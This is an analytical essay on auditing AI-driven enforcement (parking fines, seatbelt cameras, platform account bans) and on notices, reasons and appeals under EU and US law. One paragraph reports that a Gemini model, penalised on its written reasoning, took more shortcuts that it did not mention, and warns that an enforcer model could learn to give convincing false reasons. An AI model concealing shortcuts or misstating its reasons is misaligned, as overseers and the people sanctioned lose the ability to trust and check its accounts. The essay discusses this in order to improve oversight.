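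The authority illustrates the problem with averages from nine municipalities. Out of 1,000 scans, 11 lead to a fine, two drivers object and one of them wins. The authority assumes that one other driver was wrongly fined but didn't object. That makes the false positive rate only 0.2% of scans, but two of the 11 fines are wrong, or 18% (the authority gives 15%). At 370 million scans a year, a 0.2% rate would produce about 750,000 undeserved fines. The municipalities' data support an error rate of only roughly one in ten fines, because the second wrongful fine is an informed guess.

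The number-plate readers are usually accurate, and most of the problems have other causes. A passing camera may not show that a driver is unloading, or that a disabled person's parking card is behind the windscreen. Municipalities still often treat the readers' accuracy as the accuracy of the whole process.

A person checked each suspected case before the municipality issued a fine, but in four of the nine municipalities that person only looked at pictures in an office. A member of parliament asked whether such a high error rate called for compulsory human checks. In *beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder*, interior minister Heerma (2026) replied that the municipalities already had human checks and that these did not guarantee correct fines. He left it to the municipalities to reduce the errors.

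### Why successful appeals undercount errors

Operators like to count successful appeals because they already have the numbers. Suppose a fifth of the 1,980 people the city wrongly fined appeal, and half of those win. The city cancels 198 fines, about 5% of the total, and announces that 95% of its fines were sound. But the other 1,782 people were also wrongly fined, and they paid, missed the deadline or failed to prove their case.

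The withdrawal rate for Western Australia's AI seatbelt camera fines depends on whether it is measured against all fines or only those reviewed. The state withdrew about 2,000 fines, worth A$1.1 million, in the cameras' first six months (Ho, 2026, *About 2,000 fines withdrawn since AI road safety cameras introduced in WA*). The road safety minister defended the system by pointing out that 96% of fines had stood, but WhichCar's *Majority of AI Seatbelt Fines Overturned in Western Australia* (2026) reports that the state had issued 53,890 fines and scrapped 60% of those it reviewed.

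Both percentages can be right. Together they imply that the state reviewed about 3,300 fines and did not review about 50,000. The minister's figure counts every unreviewed fine as correct, and the 60% mostly reflects drivers who had a reason to complain, so neither estimates the share of all fines that were wrong.

Counting successful appeals can also overstate the number of errors, because officials sometimes cancel a correct fine out of sympathy. The Dutch authority notes that some municipalities' figures for successful objections include fines cancelled because of other circumstances. Appeals are a good way to find unexpected kinds of mistake, but the city needs a random sample to estimate how common they are.

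### Drawing the samples

The city should start by drawing 400 of the month's 3,780 fines at random and having people check them. If a share p of the sample is wrong, the margin of error for a sample of n fines is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.52 and n = 400, the margin of error is 0.049, or about 5 percentage points. The city can say with 95% confidence that between 47% and 57% of its fines are wrong. Halving the margin would require a sample of 1,600 fines, which is hardly worthwhile because the first sample already shows that the system is unfit to issue fines by itself.

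The checkers should not know what the system decided, because people tend to trust a machine's answer. The city can include photographs that led to no fine in the pile. It should also send an inspector with a tape measure behind the camera van on a few randomly chosen days, since a photograph that misled the model may mislead a person too.

Missed breaches are much harder to find. The 196,220 photographs that led to no fine include 200 breaches, or about one in 1,000. A random sample of 400 would contain none about two times in three, and the city might conclude that it misses no breaches. The problem is common because AI is often used to reduce the number of pictures people look at. In Queensland, it cut the number of phone and seatbelt cases that needed human review by 98%, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. Staff can't know how many offences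 the AI overlooks unless they also sample the pictures it discards.

The city should therefore draw this sample from photographs that nearly led to a fine. Suppose 5,000 photographs score between 0.50 and 0.80, and 150 of the missed breaches are among them. A random sample of 400 from this group would contain about 12 breaches. Scaling up gives a rough but useful estimate of 150 for the whole group, with a plausible range of about 90 to 260. The sample excludes the 50 missed breaches with lower scores, so the city also needs residents' complaints and the inspector's measurements. It must not apply the 3% rate from this group to all 196,220 photographs, which would give an estimate of almost 6,000 missed breaches.

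To check for unequal treatment, the city should calculate error rates separately for each kind of shop and each district. Berman's *A Government of Laws and Not of Machines* recounts the best-known example of such a disparity. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score for defendants, wrongly labelled Black people as risks about twice as often as white people, a finding that the score's defenders disputed. A general sample may be too small for such comparisons. If only 40 of the 400 sampled fines went to florists, the margin of error for florists is about 15 percentage points, so the city should sample extra fines from the groups it is worried about.

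The sample also can't show whether the cameras visit some streets too often. Some Dutch municipalities send scan cars more often to areas with many past fines. The data protection authority warns that this could lead to indirect discrimination. Suppliers say their planning software prevents this by setting a minimum number of checks for every district. A city could add some randomly chosen visits and compare how many breaches it finds per visit.

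### Who decides the true answer

A tape measure can settle most disputes about a 40% limit, but no similar tool exists for "unreasonable" or "harassment", so the auditor needs people to decide which cases are breaches. They should judge by the declared rule, not just by the operator's internal method, because Robodebt's debts could match the department's method perfectly and still be unlawful. If a court or appeals panel has interpreted the rule, its interpretation takes precedence.

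Several people should judge each case separately, and the operator should publish how often they disagreed. Suppose a platform audits 400 removed posts. The reviewers agree that 300 broke the rule and 40 did not, and they split over the other 60. The error rate is then between 10% and 25%. Having a third reviewer break the ties would produce a single number but hide that the rule is unclear for 60 of the posts. A platform that punishes people should treat these cases as doubtful and not count them towards a ban.

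Changing the reviewers' instructions can change the measured result even if users behave as before. For example, the measured share of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organized their work.

Meta also said it would use AI to help measure how common violations are. This would make larger samples practical, but a model shouldn't be the only check on a similar model, since both may misread a rule in the same way. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) promises that human experts will stay in charge of evaluating its AI systems. To keep that promise, the experts need to label some cases without seeing the AI's answer.

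### Meta's account bans

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more AI to enforce its rules, "with fewer over-enforcement mistakes" (Meta, 2026). The same month, Camille Hanson learned that Meta had marked her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. She and her husband used them to run an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation of her case and others. A Meta spokesman responded that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about.

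These percentages leave out most of what an assessor would need, including how many mistakes the human staff made. If staff got 100 out of 1,000 bans wrong, an AI with a 13% lower error rate would get 87 out of 1,000 wrong. If the AI also issued twice as many bans, it would make 174 mistakes. It is unclear whether the comparison covers account bans or only posts, whether the AI and the staff judged the same cases, and who decided which answers were right. A comparison with staff also doesn't show how the new tools compare with the old ones that made the disputed decisions.

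The error rate depends on what counts as a mistake. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese report on the same investigation, describes what happened to the five accounts. Meta admitted that it had banned two by mistake, including Hanson's, and said it had good reason to ban a third. Hackers had taken over the other two and used them to break Meta's child safety rules, so Meta called those bans correct, though it restored both accounts. One belonged to Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that commemorates the end of American slavery and had broken no rule herself. Meta therefore counts two wrong bans out of five, but counting every ban where the owner did nothing wrong gives four. Five cases picked by journalists can't give an error rate, but they show that the choice of definition could double it.

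Meta does publish a general error rate. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that around 91% of enforcement on Facebook and 92% on Instagram was correct at the end of the first half of 2026. For an earlier quarter, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives mistaken removals as about one in ten of all removals and less than one in 1,000 of all posts. The second figure resembles the supplier's "99% accurate". Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that it meant more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

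Meta's method for measuring its error rate is sound but limited. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says that reviewers relabel samples of the content Meta has acted on, sometimes in pairs with a third person to break ties. But Meta checks its own work, and the error rate covers content. Meta gives no separate rate for account bans, which harm people far more than the loss of a post. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) reports that platforms submitted more than 20 million account suspensions and 10 million terminations a month to an EU database in the second half of 2025, and that Meta was responsible for the vast majority.

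A sample of removed posts will miss bans that don't involve a post. In October 2026, Meta said that an AI tool, Claude, had triggered the suspension of No Kings, an American protest movement, from Instagram. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) reports that the accounts' "reading" activity had set off a security system. Averages can also hide short failures. Meta disclosed that a bug had more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025, so an operator should check for sudden jumps every day as well as auditing every quarter.

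### What Twitter left online

False positives produce complaints, but missed breaches may go unnoticed for years. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) looked for missed breaches on Twitter, now X. The researchers sampled 540,000 tweets from all 375 million public tweets posted on 21 September 2022. Three trained native speakers labelled each sampled tweet according to Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct. Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online.

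About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Compared with inoffensive tweets, hateful ones were only slightly more likely to disappear, while scams were 29 percentage points more likely to. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, although the sample was too small to detect modest differences. Yet Twitter's last transparency report before its sale presented hate speech as one of the categories it acted on most, and counting removals alone doesn't measure how much a platform has missed.

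The study can't show who removed each missing tweet, since users also delete their own. Twitter also changed owners during the five months, so the result doesn't describe one management's enforcement. Neither point makes the enforcement look stricter, and any deletions by users would mean that Twitter itself removed even less than 20%.

Grimm had the opposite experience on the same platform in October 2021, when he tweeted that he looked forward to oil company bosses facing capital punishment for genocide. Within seconds, Twitter's AI removed the tweet and locked his account. He found the written policy clear and reasonable, and it excused some wishes of harm expressed in outrage, but his appeals failed. His tweet arguably did break the rule, and one case can't show how often this happened. Still, Tonneau and colleagues found several tweets that openly called for mass violence against protected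 groups and that had stayed up for five months. Users could not have predicted either outcome from the policy.

Tonneau and colleagues also tested whether AI could have done better by itself. No score threshold caught most of the hateful tweets without catching a lot of innocent ones, many of which were just rude or quoted hate to discuss it. But about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score, so the scores were a good way to choose which tweets people should review. The researchers estimated that human review guided by AI could prevent 80% of exposure to English-language hate for about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. If so, Twitter missed so much largely because of how it chose to spend its money.

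### Equally accurate models, different people

Suppose the city trains two models on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers that start the training. Both catch 90% of breaches and wrongly flag 1% of innocent photographs, so their audits look identical, but they may flag different photographs. If each model has 1,980 false positives and they share 1,200 of them, each wrongly fines 780 people whom the other would not have fined, and the only reason is the random numbers used in training.

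Gomez, Machado and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) that models which detect toxic posts about equally well can give conflicting labels to the same post, even when developers change something as trivial as the random starting point.

Berman argues that mistakes of this kind are arbitrary in a way that matters to the rule of law, because a model relies on correlations in its data and may get a person's case wrong for reasons unrelated to that person's conduct. She recommends machine learning where officials already have wide discretion and mistakes do little harm, and opposes it where the law tightly constrains the decision. For the city, this would mean using the model to decide which streets inspectors visit, but not whom to fine.

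Human inspectors also disagree, and a shopkeeper's fine may depend on who is on duty. Berman's division is still sensible for a system in which half the fines are wrong. It seems too strict for a system in which a camera measures width accurately and ordinary code applies the 40% limit, because the remaining mistakes would be small measurement errors near the limit. An operator can find arbitrary decisions by training several equally good models and comparing their answers, and should send cases to a person when the models disagree. Models that agree can still be wrong, since they may all have learned the same prejudice from the same labels.

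### When every breach is caught

A system can pass all these tests and still change what a rule means in practice. Suppose inspectors have always ignored stands that cover between 40% and 45% of the pavement, and these stands account for 1,200 of the city's 2,000 monthly breaches. If the system catches 90% of them, it issues 1,080 fines a month that no inspector would have issued, all of which are listed as correct in the table of errors. An assessor can detect the change only by looking at past enforcement or asking experienced inspectors what they would have done.

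There is a good case for ending the leniency. Inspectors may be kinder to the café where they eat lunch than to a newcomer's fruit stall, while a camera would treat both the same. Pedestrians also lose space whenever an inspector lets a violation pass. And if the city enforces a foolish limit against everyone, influential shopkeepers will press the council to change it. With only occasional enforcement, the limit can stay in force for decades, and inspectors can use it against people they dislike.

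However, lawmakers may have chosen the wording and the penalty because they expected officials to use discretion. Hartzog and colleagues argue that inefficiency protects people from perfect enforcement of laws written with leniency in mind. For example, if inspectors catch one breach in 50, a $100 fine costs a shopkeeper an average of $2 per breach. If cameras catch 90%, the average is $90. Switching to cameras therefore strengthens the deterrent without a council vote, although the council may want that.

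Penalties can also pile up before people know they have done anything wrong. Dutch scan cars return often, but their fines arrive by post days later, so a driver can collect several for one mistake. One resident received nine undeserved fines and a wheel clamp after reporting a new number plate that the municipality failed to record properly. In Western Australia, drivers have lost their licences after AI cameras detected seatbelt and phone offences, including some by passengers or children, according to the OECD's *AI Traffic Cameras in Western Australia Cause License Loss and Fines* (2026).

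The argument against favouritism is a reason to make leniency equal, not to eliminate it. A city can publish a 5-point tolerance and program the system to apply it to everyone. Mercy is harder to program for a florist whose stand blocks the pavement because her van has broken down, so a person should be able to cancel such fines and record why.

If the city does want to remove the tolerance, it should warn shopkeepers before the practice ends. A shopkeeper with a stand at 42% can't claim that she never knew the limit, but she may have bought the stand because inspectors had accepted others like it for 20 years. The city should announce that inspectors have allowed up to 45% and give the date from which it will fine anything above 40%. It should also state any margin it will keep for measurement error, any exceptions, and how it will count repeated detections. It shouldn't issue a second fine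 for the same stand until the owner has had time to receive the first.

Before making that announcement, the city should test the stricter system without penalties, as it would a model update, and give the council the results. The council could then decide whether to lower the $100 fine. If the council finds from the photographs that most of those stands bother nobody, it should raise the limit to 45%.

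## Give notice, reasons and an appeal

Even if the city cuts wrong fines to 5% of the total, one in 20 fined shopkeepers has broken no rule. The city can estimate the number of wrongly fined shopkeepers from a random sample, but it can identify only those in the sample. The others have to come forward, which they can do only if they know what the city thinks they did.

### What a notice has to contain

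Suppose the city sends the florist this letter:

> Our system has detected a violation of the pavement ordinance at your business. We have added a fine of $100 to your account. We take the safety of our streets seriously. Visit our website to learn more.

Every sentence could be true, and she still couldn't answer it. She puts out a flower stand, a sign and two buckets most days, and she can't tell which of them caused the fine, or on which day. All she can write back is that she is sorry or that she disagrees. She could do much more with this letter:

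> On Tuesday 3 March at 10:04, a city camera photographed a flower stand outside your shop at 12 Mill Street. The pavement there is 2.50 metres wide and the stand covered 1.15 metres of it, or 46%. The limit is 40% (pavement guideline, version of 1 January), so a stand of up to 1 metre would have been allowed. The photograph is enclosed. Software found the stand and measured it. Nobody checked the result before we sent this letter. The fine is $100, and there is no other penalty. We will not fine you again for this stand before 24 March. You can appeal free of charge until 10 April, online, by post or at the town hall. You might tell us, for example, that the measurement is wrong, that the stand isn't yours or that your van had broken down. You can also ask an inspector to come and measure. Someone who had no part in this decision will reply with reasons within 14 days. You don't have to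 pay while you wait. If you lose, you can take the case to the municipal court.

The photograph may show her that the stand belongs to the shop next door. She can check the measurements with a tape measure, and she knows what size of stand to use tomorrow even if she doesn't appeal. The line about software is useful because people and software make different mistakes. Once she knows that nobody looked at the picture, she has reason to check whether a shadow made the stand look wider.

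The city can leave out its van's timetable. The letter still reveals the time of one visit, which is another reason to vary the hours.

A platform that closes an account has to quote or show the offending post in its notice, because the user can no longer log in to find it. The notice also has to list the consequences for connected services. In November 2026 the developer Ed Andersen wrote that Google had frozen his payments account after he tried to pay for fried chicken with his phone. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he also said the freeze stopped his advertising income and suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that pays its creators.

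### The Oversight Board's first case on a permanent ban

In 2025, Meta permanently closed an Instagram account with over 70,000 followers for breaking its rules. It then asked the Oversight Board to review the decision. The board usually rules on individual pieces of content, although in 2021 it reviewed the indefinite suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. The board's ruling of 4 June 2026 was its first on a permanent ban.

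Meta submitted five of the account's posts. Two showed a bullseye over a woman journalist's face. In another, the account holder called her a "whore" and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure. He also used an anti-gay slur against politicians. In another post, he shared a picture of a couple who appeared to be having oral sex on public transport, claimed they belonged to a religious minority and called for their deportation.

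Meta's staff, not an automated system, decided on this ban. The journalist complained to people she knew at the company, who escalated her complaint to internal teams twice. The first time, Meta removed only the "whore" post and gave the account a strike, which counts towards later penalties. The second time, it found the bullseyes and closed the account, which had almost enough strikes for automatic removal.

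The board upheld the ban and the removal of all five posts. It considered the bullseyes credible threats to shoot the journalist. Meta had already restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, and the account holder had not changed his behaviour. The journalist gave the board a statement, but the board had none from the man who lost his account, because Meta had brought the case and he had not appealed. He might have had little defence for the bullseyes, but the lack of a statement from him is an awkward gap in a decision largely about fair procedure.

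The board was much less satisfied with Meta's rules. A user has to consult two policies and three other pages to find out what can get an account closed. Meta can ban someone for a single "egregious" violation or for accumulated strikes, but its examples of egregious violations are incomplete and hard to distinguish from "severe" strikes. The pages also contradict each other about whether users may lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes or after ten.

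Instagram users can't look up all the penalties they face, because Meta's detailed list of restrictions covers only Facebook. Meta told the board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts that break its rules, and only stops them from broadcasting live, for increasingly long periods, before banning them permanently. Only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, and many of those never do, so the board doubted that this penalty has much effect. It suggested temporarily making accounts read-only, which would give people a real warning before a permanent ban.

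When Meta's staff decide whether a violation is egregious, they consider factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". The board found these factors so open-ended that different reviewers could reach different results from the same information. But it also warned that overly prescriptive rules lead to a "robotic analysis" in which reviewers miss signs of danger. It wanted Meta to adopt a more detailed framework that still leaves room for context, and to tell users about it. It thought the lack of such guidance may explain why Meta repeatedly failed to act on the threats.

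More than 750 public comments met the board's terms for submission. Most came from users who did not understand why Meta had disabled their accounts, or who believed the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content. Many also thought software had made the decision and rejected their appeal, in some cases within moments. The complaints about automation come from these comments, not from the case the board decided. People who write to the board are not a representative sample of banned users, and the board called their reports anecdotal. However, it had received similar complaints since 2020, and it has no authority to hear them as appeals.

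Because the case was a pilot, the Oversight Board set out principles for the whole industry and made no formal recommendations to Meta. Under these principles, companies should publish which violations lead straight to a ban, how many strikes lead to each penalty, and what their staff consider. They should promptly notify users of the rule, the sanction and the options for appeal, in a language the user understands. Users should also learn whether a government asked for the review and what part automation played, and keep access to this information after a ban. Appeals should let users argue their case in writing, and companies should prioritize human review in borderline cases.

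The board does not list the conduct among the things a notice must specify, although the record of past violations it wants users to have would presumably identify the posts. It would be better to require expressly that the notice identify the conduct, because a user accused of posting child abuse material can hardly defend herself without knowing which picture the company means.

### What the law requires

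EU law already requires platforms to do much of this. Article 14 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires them to explain their restrictions in clear language in their terms, including their use of algorithms and human review. They must also tell users about significant changes to the terms. Article 17 requires a provider to give a specific statement of reasons when it removes or demotes content, or suspends an account, because the user posted something illegal or against its terms. The statement must cover the restriction and its duration, the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and how to seek redress. It is less clear whether Article 17 covers a suspension for suspicious activity that involves no post.

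The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to public bodies as well as companies. If a decision with legal or similarly serious effects is based solely on automated processing, the person concerned can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case of the Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract. The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The credit agency could not satisfy this by sending her a complex formula or a description of every step, and the system's complexity did not excuse it from explaining. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The florist's letter does this in its line about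 a stand of up to 1 metre.

A city might try to avoid the GDPR duty by having an official click "approve" on every fine, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. The court's earlier judgment in SCHUFA, from 2023, makes this harder. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The same reasoning might well apply to an official who approves nearly everything the model flags, but the court did not decide that in SCHUFA.

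Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies even if the decision isn't fully automated, but it covers only systems on a list of high-risk uses. The list includes decisions on public benefits, but not social media moderation as such, and probably not a camera that measures flower stands.

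In the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 86 falls under the act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But people probably can't rely on the right before 2 December 2027, when the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk start to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed those rules in July. If a high-risk system is already in use on 2 December 2027, the act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that installs a system earlier in 2027 and leaves it unchanged may therefore owe claimants no explanation under Article 86 until 2030.

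American law has no comparable general duty for private platforms, because constitutional due process binds only public bodies. In the Houston teachers' case, the judge relied on a due process rule that a public employer must tell an employee facing dismissal the reasons in enough detail for the employee to show any error in them. The teachers could not show errors in their scores, whether from a typing mistake or a software bug, because they had no way to recalculate the scores. The school district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

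A $100 fine calls for less procedure than the loss of a career. Under Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), American courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much a further safeguard would reduce it, and what that safeguard would cost the government. By that test, the city should at least enclose the photograph, since this costs almost nothing and more than half of the fines were wrong in the system with the 0.80 threshold.

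### Is the stated reason the real one?

A detailed notice can still give a false reason. In the Austrian case, the credit agency told the customer that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy, but the profile actually used led to the opposite result. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that, if so, the agency had to explain the difference.

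When people don't trust an explanation or don't have one, they come up with their own. On 28 November 2026, a developer called Noah posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account. He said the ban came while he was trying to complete an identity check required by Antigravity, Google's AI coding app. Many developers concluded that using Google's AI tools could cost them their email and photos. Google restored the account within a day. It later said, in a statement Sharma quotes, that systems that look for hijacked accounts had suspended it by mistake and that the suspension had "nothing to do with AI usage".

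The two explanations call for different responses. A user who believes the developers' explanation will avoid Google's AI tools, but that won't protect them from a false hijacking alarm. A user who knows that Google suspects a hijacking can prove who they are. Outsiders can't confirm Google's explanation from a public statement, but an independent reviewer could if the company's log records which system acted and on what signal.

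Reasons are harder to check when a language model writes them. In October 2026 Google reported an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. By Google's count, the model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model was not fining anyone, so these figures don't show how often an AI enforcer would give false reasons. But a city could easily make a similar mistake by rewarding a model for explanations that appeal officers find convincing. The model may then learn to write more convincing explanations while still deciding on the same hidden grounds.

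The city can avoid much of this problem by filling in the notice from the log instead of having a model generate an explanation afterwards. If the model measures the stand and ordinary code compares the result with 40%, the letter shows the calculation that produced the fine. If a language model makes the whole decision, the city has to test the stated reason by editing the photograph to make the stand narrower and running the case again.

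People also misstate their reasons, and some defenders of opaque algorithms argue that the human mind is equally a black box. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, reply that the law asks officials for a justification, not an account of what happened in their brains. An inspector may have fined the florist because he was in a bad mood, but if her stand covered 46% of the pavement, the fine is still justified under the guideline. The hidden cause matters more over many cases. If the inspector's moods are worst outside one family's shops, that family will pay more than its share of justified fines, and only a comparison with other shops will reveal the pattern.

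Operators should also have to stand by the reason they gave. Since SEC v. Chenery (1943), American courts have judged a federal agency's decision only on the grounds the agency relied on. Under the same principle, if the florist shows that her stand covered only 38%, the city can't justify the fine by pointing to her hanging baskets instead. It has to cancel the fine and, if a rule on baskets was in force at the time, send a new notice that she can answer. This requirement gives operators a strong incentive to state their real reason from the start.

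### Explaining the system or the decision

Publishing one good explanation of the whole system would take less work than giving every sanctioned person their own reasons, and Lazar thinks it can be enough. In his view, those who govern owe explanations primarily to the political community, not only to the person they sanction. If officials reach the right result by improper means, that person may have little to complain about, but the officials have deprived everyone else of a say in how they use power. The community doesn't need a separate explanation of every decision, as long as officials could give one if asked. How much detail they owe depends on the stakes and on what is feasible. Removing one post may matter little to its author, while millions of removals can change public debate, so Lazar considers explaining the system more urgent.

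Sarid and Ben-Zvi find this kind of explanation inadequate for the individual. They imagine an official who refuses an application for benefits and, when asked why, explains who appointed her, under which laws, and how careful she is to avoid bias. All of this may be true, but it doesn't explain why the applicant was refused. They argue that the state treats people as rational beings only if it explains why it used its power against them in particular. They accept that agencies may sometimes use inscrutable algorithms, because greater speed or accuracy may outweigh the drawback of missing reasons.

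In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases an individual right on "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to represent their interests to decision-makers, adapt their conduct to the rules and get mistakes corrected. Josef K., in Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of these things because nobody tells him what he is accused of. Her real-world example is from Washington, D.C., where teachers lost their jobs partly because of a proprietary model and could find nobody to explain why. She limits the right to institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, which can include companies. She would also have free experts explain how a system treats the population as a whole. Such an expert could tell the florist that the city's cameras overestimate the width of dark stands, which the florist could never learn from her own letter.

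Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject a general right of this kind. They argue that it is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, the research group MINT's summary of their article. That is plausible for trivial decisions, such as whether to send an email to a spam folder.

For sanctions, the two kinds of explanation serve different purposes, and Lazar describes Vredenburgh's argument as complementary to his own. A voter who wonders whether the city should have cameras needs the rules and the error rates. These won't help the florist with her fine, because it may be wrong even if 95% of fines are correct.

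The reasons she is given need not explain how the model works. Sarid and Ben-Zvi exempt systems whose output a person can check independently, such as software that matches a face to a photograph. The pavement camera is one such system, because the florist can measure her stand without knowing how the software found its edges. But when a platform closes an account because the user's overall behaviour resembles fraud, the user can't check the resemblance, and a general description of the fraud model gives her nothing to dispute. As with the marketplace's matching backdrops, a fraud score should only start an investigation. Before closing the account, the platform needs a finding that it can put in a notice.

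### When AI also hears the appeal

An appeal system should work for people without contacts or an audience. Meta permanently disabled Jasmine Ault's Facebook and Instagram accounts, which held 20 years of photos, posts and contacts. She couldn't reach a human, and Meta's AI closed her case without letting her appeal, according to TechRadar's October 2026 article *‘It feels almost sick to me’*. Noah fared better with Google, but millions of people had seen his post, and a Google DeepMind employee had publicly promised to fix the problem. The journalist in the Instagram case also got help through people she knew.

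The Oversight Board points out that an appeal is not effective if the company reruns the decision through the same automated process. If a shadow caused the city's model to make an error, the same model will repeat that error on appeal, so something has to change. The florist could add a photograph of a tape measure across the pavement, or the city could use a different method of measurement. The appeal system should not receive the original result, and its answer should respond to what she wrote. Even with these changes, an error may recur if the two models are similar and share a weakness.

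Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act already bars larger platforms from deciding appeals solely by automated means. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and users have at least six months to complain, free of charge. But a person who confirms whatever the software recommends adds little, as the Dutch parking fines showed. The reviewer needs the full evidence, enough time and the power to overturn the decision.

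A sensible rule is to let AI grant appeals but not reject them when the penalty is serious. If the florist's photograph clearly shows that her stand covers 35%, software can cancel the fine within seconds. If it doesn't, a person decides. Wrongly granting an appeal costs the city $100, which is less serious than making an innocent person pay. Some people would send fake pictures of tape measures, which AI can now produce easily, so inspectors should visit a random selection of successful appellants.

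This would not require many staff. If a fifth of the 3,780 people fined each month appeal, there are 756 appeals. If software grants half of them and a person spends 15 minutes on each of the rest, the work takes about 95 hours a month, less than one full-time job. The numbers are much larger for platforms, which terminate more than 10 million accounts a month in the EU, going by Grimm's figures. If 1% of those users appealed and each appeal took ten minutes, the platforms would need about 100 full-time reviewers between them. At 10%, they would need about 1,000, which would be expensive but affordable for companies of this size.

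The penalty should normally wait until the appeal is over. The city can hold off collecting the fine, and a platform can make an account read-only so that its owner keeps her photographs and contacts. Threats like the bullseyes are an exception. Leaving them online would put someone in danger, so the platform can remove them at once and still let the user appeal.

The city can test whether its appeal system works by taking 100 fines that its audit found to be wrong and 100 that it found to be right, and submitting appeals written the way shopkeepers write them. If the system cancels only 30 of the wrong fines, most innocent people who appeal will lose. If it cancels 95 of the wrong fines and 90 of the right ones, its decisions hardly depend on the evidence. The share of real appeals that succeed doesn't show whether the system works, because it also depends on who appeals.

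A successful appeal should also help people who didn't appeal. Tribunals repeatedly rejected Robodebt's income averaging, but the department kept using the method on everyone else. If the florist shows that a shadow caused the model's error, the city should look for other fines with the same fault, cancel them and refund people who have already paid.
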